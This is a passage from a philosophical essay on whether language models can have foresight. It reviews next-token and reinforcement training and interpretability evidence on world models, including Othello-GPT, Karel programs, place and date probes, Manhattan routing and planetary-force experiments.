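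Scott Alexander's essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, also gives AI companies the role of evolution. He compares next-token training to how a brain learns by predicting its next sensory input. The comparison depends on predictive coding, a disputed theory of the brain. It also leaves out that an animal's own movements affect what it senses next. The animal can therefore learn what its actions lead to, which is important for foresight, but a network that reads a fixed text cannot.

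In his essay "Animals vs Ghosts" (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls next-token training "our crappy evolution", because it gives a network a useful starting point before reinforcement learning, much as evolution gives an animal a useful brain at birth. But he also says this stage is basically supervised learning, which hardly exists in the animal kingdom. It relies on trillions of worked examples to copy, which were not available to evolution.

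Quintin Pope rejects the comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* because what an animal learns during its life dies with it, while a training run keeps its updates. However, what a model picks up during a conversation is also usually lost when the conversation ends, unless another program saves it.

### Text, rewards and prompts

The premise about the fixed archive is accurate for next-token training, but text contains a lot of information about the world its authors were describing. Dalla Riva proved that a model can reach the lowest possible loss only if it distinguishes all the states of the world that affect the next token somewhere in its training text. Suppose that "towel" comes next with probability 0.8 when a pan is hot and 0.2 when it is cold, and that both cases are equally common. A model that can't tell them apart does best by predicting 0.5 every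 time, and its average loss is 0.19 higher than if it could.

If only one token in a thousand depends on the temperature of a pan, the overall penalty for ignoring the temperature falls to about 0.0002, so training may never pick up the distinction. The theorem describes the best possible model, which training may not find. It also concerns states of the world, which a model could represent without predicting what an action would change.

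The third premise, that the model doesn't act, is the most relevant to foresight. In next-token training, the next input is the next token of the text, whatever the network predicted. A bad prediction raises the loss, but the network never has to continue from it.

This makes foresight less likely to develop, but doesn't exclude it. Many of the people who wrote the text were looking ahead, and one way to predict a chess player's next move is to work out what the player was planning. A network can also learn to compute something that only becomes useful several words later. Later positions draw on earlier hidden states, so during training an error at a later token changes how the network computes those earlier states.

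Reinforcement learning doesn't fit the third premise at all. *ESSAM* (2026) describes it as a key step in training leading language models, and names GRPO as one of the two mainstream methods. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer gets a score relative to the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one answer out of four is right and earns a reward of 1, its advantage is about 1.7, and each wrong answer's advantage is about −0.6. The algorithm then makes the right answer more probable and the wrong ones less probable, which is very close to how Skinner's pigeon learns.

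Evolution strategies fit the Darwinian description better because they vary the network itself, as Darwinian evolution varies organisms, while GRPO varies the outputs of a single network. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) fine-tunes language models by adding random noise to the parameters of several copies and scoring each copy. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), which compares this approach with GRPO, explains that the parameters then move by an average of the noise, weighted by how well each copy scored.

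Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro mention reinforcement learning from human feedback, but compare it to sexual selection. They could point out that the two floors of the tower are almost the same mathematically. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) show that in a simple model of reinforcement, the weight on each response behaves like the share of a population that produces it. They also apply this to next-token training, where it fits less well because the network doesn't try out a token. The text supplies the right one, even if the network would never have picked it.

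A better reply is that a pigeon keeps learning all its life, while developers usize a model's parameters before releasing it. A released model can still adapt to its prompt, however, so it is less fixed than a Darwinian organism. If a user defines some invented words, the model can use them in its next sentence without any change to its parameters. *Language Model Crossover* (2023) explains that next-token training encourages this because the best way to continue a text is often to find a pattern in it and continue it.

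According to Dalla Riva's analysis, no prompt can get a model with fixed parameters to make distinctions that those parameters don't already allow. Even if the model's ability to adapt is therefore an inherited routine, that isn't enough to make the model merely Darwinian, because rats also inherit their ability to learn and nobody classes them as merely Darwinian.

### From the process to the product

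Even if every premise were true, the conclusion about foresight wouldn't follow. "Darwinian creature" can mean a creature that a Darwinian process produced, which includes all animals and therefore people, or one that has only fixed, inherited behaviour. Godfrey-Smith notes that Dennett mostly treated his categories as exclusive. Godfrey-Smith prefers nested categories, in which a Skinnerian creature is also Darwinian, and he calls a creature "merely Darwinian" if it has none of the further abilities. If training resembles evolution, then language models are Darwinian in the first sense, but one would still have to show that they lack the other abilities to conclude that they are merely Darwinian.

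Natural selection can't look ahead, yet it produced people who can, as van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro agree. So a process without foresight can build a system that has it. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a mistake they call the "redescription fallacy". Because training rewards a network for predicting tokens, people conclude that it does nothing else and therefore can't reason. This confuses the objective that shaped a system with how the system works. Alexander gives the example of a monk who takes a vow of celibacy even though evolution shaped his brain for reproduction.

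He also describes research at Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network represents its position in the line as a point on a curve in about six dimensions, and compares positions by rotating such curves. Nobody could have worked out this method from the training objective, even though predicting a line break is next-token prediction.

A sceptic can argue more modestly that training makes foresight less likely. The instructions for building a human brain had to fit into a genome of about 750 megabytes, which favoured compact, general solutions. Gradient descent adjusts billions of parameters directly and can store far more separate patterns. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares offer the "wild guess" that a 2024 model was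 mostly an enormous collection of fairly shallow memorised patterns. They also thought that it could imagine and plan to some extent, and that the models of 2025 seemed less shallow. If they are right about the memorised patterns, training is more likely to produce a cached policy, but other results are possible.

Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro can reply that they never offered a proof. They write that training "may represent" a Darwinian process, and their point about Chomsky only requires that training differ from what children do. They can also say that the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that a trained model has foresight, which is reasonable because good behaviour can come from a cached policy. But claims that a model lacks something need evidence too, and their main ground for concluding that language models are not goal-directed is that the models were trained only to predict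 text. For grammar, they recommend the better approach of testing trained models on constructions that hardly any text contains. The same approach would work for foresight.

### Using language without being Popperian

Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro describe the training text as the output of "human Gregorian intelligence", but don't consider whether a model trained on it might be Gregorian itself. In Dennett's scheme, words improve an inner environment that the creature already has. If the inner environment has to come first, a system without foresight can repeat the language of planning but can't use it to plan.

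Godfrey-Smith's account of animals gives little support to the idea that the floors must come in a fixed order. He finds such an order up to the Skinnerian floor, since the animals known to learn by trial and error also seem capable of classical conditioning. Above that, the paths branch and sometimes rejoin. Bees can learn to choose the larger of two objects and apply the rule to new sizes. They can also map their surroundings and show a form of imitation, but they seem to lack a rich notion of cause. Red-footed tortoises and stingrays can imitate, although nobody has shown that they test actions internally, so learning from others doesn't have to come after foresight. Among machines, Winfield and Blackmore's robots skipped a floor, since they could simulate their actions but couldn't learn.

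Next-token training arguably has more in common with imitation than with natural selection, because the language model copies the results of other people's trial and error. Godfrey-Smith describes a model by Alan Rogers (1989) that shows the strengths and weaknesses of imitation. In a population where everyone else learns by trial and error, an imitator does just as well without the effort of trial and error. As imitators spread, they increasingly copy one another, and when the environment changes, many of them copy behaviour that no longer works. A language model that only imitated would have the same problem in situations its training text didn't cover.

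Imitation could still lead to foresight if the model copies a method for comparing options. A child who learns long multiplication by rote can correctly multiply two numbers that nobody has multiplied before. In the same way, a model might copy the habit of listing its options, writing down what each would lead to and rejecting the bad ones. Those written steps could then guide its choice. They would also let it take more steps in sequence than a single forward pass allows, a limit Yudkowsky and Soares put at about 500 for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers. The model would then have become Popperian by using a Gregorian tool, which reverses Dennett's order.

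A model that uses this method to list its options must still predict correctly what each one would do. It could have got the knowledge this requires from text, like Dennett's pilots who learn from a book, but it must be able to apply that knowledge to the case at hand.

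## Evidence that models represent the state of a world

A system can predict the result of an action only if it has some information about the situation, the *s* in the formula T(*s*, *a*). Most research on whether language models have such information asks whether they have a "world model", a term with at least three meanings.

### State records, maps and transition models

A state record describes the current situation, such as which chess piece is on which square, and needs updating whenever something happens. A map holds facts that stay the same, such as where Vienna is or when Charles Dickens died. A transition model, the T in the formula, describes how states change, including how they would change after actions that nobody has taken. A car's navigation system has all three: the car's position, the street map, and a way of working out where the car would be after a left turn.

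Definitions of a world model vary in strictness. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, expect a world model to simulate how states evolve over time. Millière and Buckner start from a less demanding definition, under which a representation qualifies if its structure matches the entities, relations or processes in the system's environment and the system's behaviour depends on that match. A state record or a map can meet this definition.

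Tracking the state of a world can require some knowledge of how it changes. A blindfolded person who walks through a house and always knows which room they are in must be working out the effect of each step they take, because they can't see the result. To choose between two doors by thinking ahead, they would also have to work out the effects of steps they haven't taken. Similarly, a language model that tracks a game from a list of moves has to compute the effects of those moves, but it might still be unable to compute the effect of a move that isn't in the list.

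The experiments below with the board game Othello and a simulated robot test for state records, while those with place names and dates test for maps. None tests a full transition model, although the Othello and robot experiments each produced a result relevant to one.

### Learning Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Legal moves depend on who owns each square, but a list of moves doesn't show this directly, because the same disc can change colour many times in a game.

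In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, which became known as Othello-GPT, only on such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. The model received no rules or picture of the board, and nothing in its input indicated that B4 and C4 are neighbours. It had 8 layers, with hidden states of 512 numbers. One version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on most of a collection of about 140,000 championship games. Both learned only to predict the next move, with no reward for winning.

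In new games, the move rated most probable was illegal 0.01% of the time for the random-game version, 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

To check whether the network had memorised the games, Li and colleagues removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and trained a new network on the rest. Its error rate on ordinary games was only 0.02%, even though a quarter of the game tree had been missing from its training. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues from this result that a look-up table cannot explain how Othello-GPT plays. The result seems to rule out a table of whole games, but it doesn't rule out a large collection of rules of thumb, because a rule about one corner of the board that works after the opening D6 will usually work after C5 as well.

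Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the hidden states whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with an error rate of at least 20.4%, compared with about 27% for a network with random parameters. Probes with two layers brought the error rate down to 1.7%, but it stayed above 25% for the random network.

The two-layer probes might still have done some of the work themselves. As Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out, a probe could recover the list of moves from the hidden states and work out the board from that. To rule this out, Li and colleagues edited the hidden states. They chose one square and adjusted the hidden state *x* step by step until the probe read the colour they wanted:

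*x*′ = *x* − *α* × gradient of the probe's loss for the altered board

This is gradient descent applied to a hidden state instead of to the network's parameters. They edited the hidden state at the latest move in the list, and repeated the edit in each layer from the fourth upwards. A single edit was unlikely to be enough, because later layers also receive information about the original board from earlier moves and can partly restore it.

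If the altered board allowed nine legal moves, for example, they took the network's nine most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The edited network averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 when its original predictions were scored against the altered board. In a second set of 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered boards, and the average was 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. The network can't have learned a stored response to any game with such a board, so this is the strongest evidence that it uses a state record to choose its moves.

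Li and colleagues also flipped the squares one at a time to see which ones affected the network's predicted move. In the random-game version, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal. In the championship version, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if good moves depend on the whole position.

### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why the linear probes failed. The probes were trained to predict a disc's colour, but the network records whether the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. If a high value in some direction of the hidden state means that the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, then it means a black disc on black's turn and a white disc on white's. A linear probe for colour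 has to give this direction one fixed weight, so a weight that gives the right colour on black's turns gives the wrong one on white's. A probe with two layers can take the turn into account.

Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". In the best layer, the probes got 99.6% of squares right, compared with 75% for linear probes that read colours. These categories also made it easier to edit the network's representation of the board. Adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the hidden states flipped a disc, and left an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted moves instead of 2.72. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with 0.02 errors instead of 2.73. The results also show that a probe can fail because the researcher chose the wrong categories, even when the network has the information.

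Another of their probes detected which discs the latest move had flipped, with an F1 score of 97 out of 100, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. When they removed the "flipped" signal for one disc, the network's predictions shifted towards the board on which that disc had kept its old colour, and errors measured against that board fell from 1.69 to 0.49. The flipped discs are the difference between the previous board and the present one, so the network holds information about what a move changed. This comes closest to a transition model among the Othello results, but it concerns a move already played. Nobody showed that the network computes which discs each possible next move would flip.

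*Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling* (2023) reports a similar result for a "blindfolded" navigation task in BabyAI, a simple simulated environment. In training, the model received the initial layout, an instruction in words and the sequence of actions that carried it out. Probes could read the later layouts from the model's hidden states, although its input had never included them.

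### The heuristics objection

A person following a game of Othello from a list of moves would start with the opening position and update it after each move. Othello-GPT can't do this because each update depends on the result of the previous one and so needs at least one more layer. Nanda and colleagues point out that the network would need 60 layers, one for each move in the longest game, but it has 8.

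Millière and Buckner report later research suggesting that the network learned a "bag of heuristics" instead, meaning many separate local rules, some of them conflicting, that together are usually correct. For example, one neuron responds when the latest move was A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then pushes the network towards recording B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who just moved. This is a reasonable guess because a disc on A4 often flips the discs next to it, but later layers have to correct it when it is wrong. The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

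The network seems to choose legal moves in a similar way. There are 1,036 arrangements of discs in a line that can make a move legal in Othello, and individual neurons in three of the later layers detect about three quarters of them almost perfectly. The network may also sometimes choose legal moves without first working out the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move on, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. As the board fills up, each empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler cues may be enough. Yet the network's record of the board still matters, since editing it in the second half of the game changed the predicted moves almost as reliably as before.

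This objection is compatible with the network representing the state of the board. The network may compute the board using many memorised shortcuts, but the interventions show that its later computation depends on the result. The objection does weaken the further inference that the network has the rules of Othello in a general form. Rules tied to particular squares can match the real rules in nearly every ordinary game and fail in unusual positions. Something like this may have happened with a network trained on taxi journeys, which, in Zhong and colleagues' summary, predicted next steps almost perfectly but produced invalid routes.

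However, Othello-GPT may be an unusually bad place to look for general rules. It has about 25 million parameters for a game with 64 squares, so it had room to learn many special cases. And the researchers who identified the neurons couldn't rule out that the network had also learned a more compact method.

### Re-tests with other models

All these experiments used one small model design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, each model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Error rates were much higher with less data, at 24% to 42% with 20,000 games and 8% to 17% with 2 million. Models that had already been trained on ordinary language often did worse than models that started from random parameters.

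They also compared each pair of models directly, looking for a linear transformation that would turn one model's hidden states into the other's for the same positions. The match was close, and in some cases they could identify corresponding positions with up to 99% accuracy without giving the method any matched examples. Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence than the probes, because it doesn't depend on a classifier that might pick up accidental correlations. The match does make it less likely that the board record is a quirk of one network, but networks that had learned the same heuristics from the same games would presumably match too. The evidence that a network uses its record still comes from the interventions.

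When Yuan and Søgaard asked for two moves in a row, the error rates rose to between 3% and 6% for models trained on all the random games, and to between 22% and 37% for those trained on all the championship games. They take this as a sign that one-move tests overlook the deeper decisions a player has to make, but producing two legal moves doesn't require planning. The result for the random games is also puzzling, because the game is still an ordinary one after a legal move. If the model writes the moves one at a time, the second should be about as easy as the first.

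*How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) studied another Othello model using sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into many features with only a few active at once, so researchers don't have to decide beforehand what to look for. Early layers detected patterns on the board, and deeper layers tracked the changes from move to move. Some features reflected how stable a disc was, meaning whether later moves could flip it. Stability is in a sense about the future, but a network could also work it out from the present board, for instance because a disc in a corner can never be flipped.

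### A robot and its programs

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, studied a language model that writes programs in a simplified version of Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves about an 8 by 8 grid. The five commands are move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick up a marker. Each of the 500,000 training texts had five pairs of grids, showing the world before and after a program ran, followed by the program itself. The texts left out the states in between, such as where the robot was after the third command. By the end of training, 92.4% of the programs the model wrote for new pairs of grids were correct.

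Jin and Rinard probed the model's hidden states while it was writing a program. They tried to read which way the robot would be facing at that point in the program, how far it would be from its starting place, and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. The geometric mean of the three accuracies rose during the second half of training, closely tracking the share of correct programs.

The hidden states might have contained only the starting grids and the commands so far, and the probe might have learned to run the program itself. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands meant. One version swapped left and right, and another reassigned all five commands, so that "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward. They then traced where the robot would have gone under the new meanings, and trained new probes to read those positions from the original hidden states. If the hidden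 states contained only the grids and commands, the new probes should have done about as well as the old ones.

| Probe | Present state | Left and right swapped | All commands reassigned | One step ahead | Two steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% | 61.1% | 60.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% | 75.1% | 72.5% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% | 79.2% | 77.3% |
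| Assuming no change | | | | 83.9% | 75.6% |

The new probes did worse in every case, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the model represents the real meaning of the commands. The sizes of the drops should be interpreted with some caution. Reassigning all five commands makes the robot harder to follow, because every command then moves or turns it, whereas the two marker commands in the real language do neither. Some of that drop may reflect the harder task. Swapping left and right is a fairer comparison, since the robot's path becomes a mirror image as long as it meets no obstacles. But for the same reason, a probe can compute the swapped path fairly easily from a record of the real one, so one would expect only a small drop. With the two-layer probe, the drop was 1.7 percentage points. The model probably does keep a record of the state, but much of the 82.3% could come from computation by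 the probe itself.

The last two columns are the most relevant to foresight, since they concern commands that the model had not yet written. Jin and Rinard compared the probes with a baseline that assumes the robot's state stays the same. One step ahead, the baseline beat every probe. Two steps ahead, only the two-layer probe did better, by 1.7 points. The baseline has an advantage because it starts from the true present state, which the probes have to read from the network with many errors. The probes' scores also fell much more slowly than the baseline's as the number of steps ahead increased. Jin and Rinard take this to suggest that the model encodes what it "intends to say".

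Part of this result may be due to the prompt, which contains the final grids. The hidden states may carry information about where the robot has to end up, and that alone would help to predict its next few positions. Even if the model does represent its next steps, they belong to the program it goes on to write. Jin and Rinard didn't probe for a second program that the model considered and dropped. They also changed the meaning of the commands rather than the hidden states, so their experiment shows what a probe can read from those states but doesn't test whether the model uses that information.

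### Places and dates

Othello-GPT and the Karel model were trained on artificial data, but Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, studied models trained on ordinary text, mainly Meta's Llama-2 family. They ran tens of thousands of names through each model, saved the hidden state at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from these states. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in the true values that a probe accounts for, which is 1 for a perfect probe.

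For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, R² was 0.91 for places around the world and 0.86 for places in the United States, but only 0.36 for places in New York City, many of which are obscure. It was 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died, 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books, and 0.75 for the dates of news headlines. Probes with an extra layer did hardly any better. Asking the model for the coordinates made little difference, but putting ten random tokens in front of a name made the results worse.

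Gurnee and Tegmark note that the model might only represent which country a place is in. A probe could then learn each country's coordinates during training and put every French town in the middle of France. To test this, they trained probes with one country left out and tested them on places in that country. They scored each place by the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Guessing would give 0.5. For the largest model, the average was 0.07 with all countries included and 0.16 for a country left out. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but not at the right coordinates. For New York, leaving out a borough raised the score from 0.26 to 0.43, which is not much better than guessing. The probes for dates were affected less, and leaving out a whole century of deaths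 hardly changed the result.

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) reanalyzes these data with a probe that also learns which functions of a date or place it can read most accurately. In Llama 2-7b, the years from 1950 to 2020 lie along a curve that bends through several dimensions. The probe could separate the decades and many of the US states with linear functions. The network therefore seems to represent both where something is and which group it belongs to, and the objection about countries was partly right.

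To test whether the model uses the curve, Modell also took vectors that trace it and added them to the hidden states. This could change the release year that the model gave for a song, film or book to a chosen year. Gurnee and Tegmark had already found individual neurons that respond to place or time and done some basic interventions on them.

The result is a static map. Gurnee and Tegmark write that such representations are a basic ingredient of a "dynamic causal world model", but not such a model themselves. A person planning a journey from Vienna to Budapest needs to know both where the cities are and what would happen if they boarded a particular train.

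### How far the reviews go

Philosophers who have reviewed this evidence mostly accept that the networks have representations. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions drawn from theories of mental representation, including that an internal state carries information, affects behaviour, and has a structure like that of the thing it represents. They leave open whether the models' dispositions to act are stable enough for the models to count as having beliefs and desires.

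*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents Othello-GPT as a convincing example of a network with an internal model of an external state. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) claims that the network has a hidden model of both the board and the rules. Given what researchers have found about the network's local heuristics, the evidence that it models the board is much better than the evidence that it models the rules.

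Millière and Buckner (2026) also require that a representation can be wrong, which probes and interventions don't establish on their own. In their example, a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe shows that the hidden state had marked the subject as plural, and correcting the mark also corrects the verb, that is some evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject. Researchers could do the same with Othello-GPT's rare illegal moves by checking whether the board record contained an error that would have made the move legal.

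They conclude that Othello-GPT seems to be a clear case of a world model by their modest definition. They consider it more controversial whether language models trained on ordinary text use structures that correspond to the real world. They also discuss two stronger requirements. The first is that the world model be coherent across the whole domain, and the heuristics are evidence against this. The second is that the system can use the world model "offline" to simulate possible futures and compare them. They find no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out sequences of future moves, and they say its behaviour could come from a sophisticated learned policy.

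The random-game version is unlikely to play out future moves. Its training games consisted of legal moves chosen without any aim, so knowing where a move leads would hardly help to predict whether it comes next. Looking ahead would be more useful to the championship version, because its training games came from people who were trying to win.

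## Whether those representations work as a model of how the world changes

Foresight requires a transition model that predicts results correctly even for actions the system has never taken and conditions it has never met, like the closed bridge in the delivery-robot example. The option that most needs rejecting may be one nobody has tried. Researchers can test for this ability by checking whether a network's predictions still hold in situations outside its training.

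### Routes through Manhattan

Researchers usually test a network that plays a game or follows a map by checking whether its next move is legal, but this can be a very weak test. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two different positions may also allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, until a column fills up in one of them.

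Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations. Their compression test uses two sequences that lead to the same state, such as two routes to the same corner. The model should allow the same continuations after both. Their distinction test uses sequences that lead to different states, and the model should pick out the continuations that are legal after one but not the other. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above 1%.

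They applied these tests to three networks trained from scratch on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training text gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network trained on 2.9 million shortest routes. A second trained on 31 million routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, which imitated traffic. The third trained on 91 million random walks.

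On new pairs of start and destination, all three networks wrote valid routes at least 96% of the time, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. Vafa and colleagues then forced detours by replacing the network's turn with another legal one at random steps, making sure the destination was still reachable, and letting the network continue.

| Training routes | Intersection read by probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 1% of steps | At 10% | At 50% |
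|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 tokens, so with detours at 1% of steps, roughly a third of routes would contain one. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single forced turn usually made a route invalid. The network's training data had no examples of how to continue after leaving the shortest path. A driver with a map would plan a new route from the new corner, but the network seems to have learned something closer to a cached policy for shortest routes, even though a probe could nearly always read its location from the hidden states.

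The random-walk network handled detours far better, because its training had included all sorts of turns. It still failed the compression test about half the time. The test is strict: the model fails on a pair of routes if it allows even one continuation after the first route but not after the second, and giving an illegal turn a 2% probability counts as allowing it. In the detour experiment, the network always took its most probable turn, so such small errors would rarely have shown up.

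Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk network's routes. The map had streets that pointed in impossible directions and streets that would have needed flyovers. For comparison, they drew a map from correct routes with random mistakes added at the network's error rate. This map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the network's mistakes were probably not just occasional random errors. Othello networks showed a similar contrast, with the random-game version doing well on both tests and the championship version doing badly.

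Training a network to predict further ahead has helped only slightly. Zhong and colleagues repeated the shortest-route experiment and also found that 69% of routes were valid when detours occurred at 1% of steps. They then trained networks to predict up to eight tokens at once and to keep these predictions close to the hidden states the network computed later along the true route. The best version raised the share of valid routes to 73% and the compression score from 0.11 to 0.14.

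All these networks were trained for one task, so their failures may not carry over to models trained on a large part of the internet. Vafa and colleagues also tested eight general language models, none of them reasoning models, on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. Two different sets of clues that leave the same seating arrangements possible should also permit the same further clues. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for distinction.

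### From orbits to forces

Another way to find out what a network has learned is to teach it something new from a few examples and see how it generalises. Someone who knows Newton's mechanics needs very few measurements to work out the force on a planet all along its orbit. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this idea into a test called an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when several fit the data.

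They trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

F = G*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system, the network received the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

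In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. They ran it on five samples of the network's predicted forces and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. For comparison, they used a simple method that looked up the two most similar cases by true mass, position and velocity. The program recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions all five times.

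The search program always returns some formula, so getting a different one from each sample mainly shows that the network's force predictions were too inaccurate to follow any simple law, not that it had learned five laws of gravity. The result is still damaging, because it means that a network could predict orbits almost perfectly without having learned much that helped it with forces.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that networks tend to group states by what can come next. In one experiment, a marker moves along a line of five positions. The three middle positions allow a step left, a step right or no move, while each end rules out one of the steps. A transformer trained on such moves had more trouble telling two positions apart when they allowed the same moves, scoring 0.63 compared with 0.71 for other pairs. The gap is small, but it appeared in all five types of network they tried, and in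 Othello as well. A network that confuses the second position with the fourth can still tell which single moves are allowed, but not whether the marker can take two steps to the right, which is possible only from the second.

The same study also contains more favourable evidence. A transformer trained on Othello moves could then learn to predict which colour had more discs on the board with 96% accuracy, while one without that earlier training reached 75%. Training on moves had therefore taught it something reusable, even if that was less than a full model of the game.

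The planetary result also depends on how the network's input is encoded. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token, so nothing in the input showed that neighbouring bins were close together. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the trained network with an R² of only 0.86. They argue that this is too rough to compute distances from, let alone forces.

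Liu and colleagues trained new networks on coordinates as plain numbers, adding noise so that the networks learned to tolerate small errors. They then varied how many past positions a network could see. When a network saw 100 positions, a linear probe could read the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit from the hidden states with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. With two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. They call the first kind of network Keplerian, after the astronomer who found that orbits are ellipses, and the second Newtonian.

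So a network can come to represent forces just by learning to predict the next position. But the Keplerian networks predicted orbits more accurately, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would choose one of those. The difference would matter if someone intervened, for example by using a rocket to push the planet sideways. The old ellipse would then give the wrong path, but the force at the planet's present position would still be right. Liu and colleagues expect Newtonian networks to handle such unfamiliar cases better, but they didn't test this. They also relied on probes alone, so we don't know whether the networks used the force to make their predictions.

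Vafa and colleagues ran a small version of the force experiment, with only five solar systems, on three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each prompt, they listed 450 positions of a planet, gave a number for ten of them, and asked for the missing numbers without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor. Newton's law must have appeared many times in the training text of all three models, so they presumably had trouble recognising that it applied.

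### Structures that appear only in the prompt

Developers can't retrain a language model for every new situation, so it often has to learn how a situation works from the prompt. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, using long lists of unrelated words. In some lists, each word stood for a square on a hidden 4-by-4 or 5-by-5 grid, and the list recorded a random walk from square to square. Other lists gave pairs of neighbours on a line of 16 or 25 words. The researchers used four models whose parameters are public, OLMo 2 and three from the Gemma 3 family.

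As the lists got longer, the hidden states for neighbouring words generally moved closer together, until their arrangement resembled the grid or line. The models had built a map of a layout that existed only in the prompt, but they had trouble using it. When the walk was at the start of a model's own reply and the model only had to continue it, the next word was usually legal. When the same walk was in the user's message, so that a few formatting tokens came between the walk and the answer, the models did much worse, even though their hidden states reflected the layout equally well in both cases.

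In a harder task, the model read the walk, then several examples of a rule such as "go two squares down", and had to apply the rule to another word. This is close to applying a transition model twice, since the walk only shows single steps. The models reached about 40% at best on the 4 by 4 grid and did poorly in most other versions. When Lepori and colleagues gave the coordinates of every word, some models got more than 75% right on that grid, so the rule itself wasn't the main obstacle. They also found that a word's hidden states reflected the grid less faithfully in the examples than in the walk. They call a representation "inert" if a probe can find it but it has no effect on the answer.

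Four reasoning models attempted the same task: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some did much better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when the prompt described the layout, so they too could work out the rule. Hints about the shape of the grid helped, but no model reached perfect accuracy with them.

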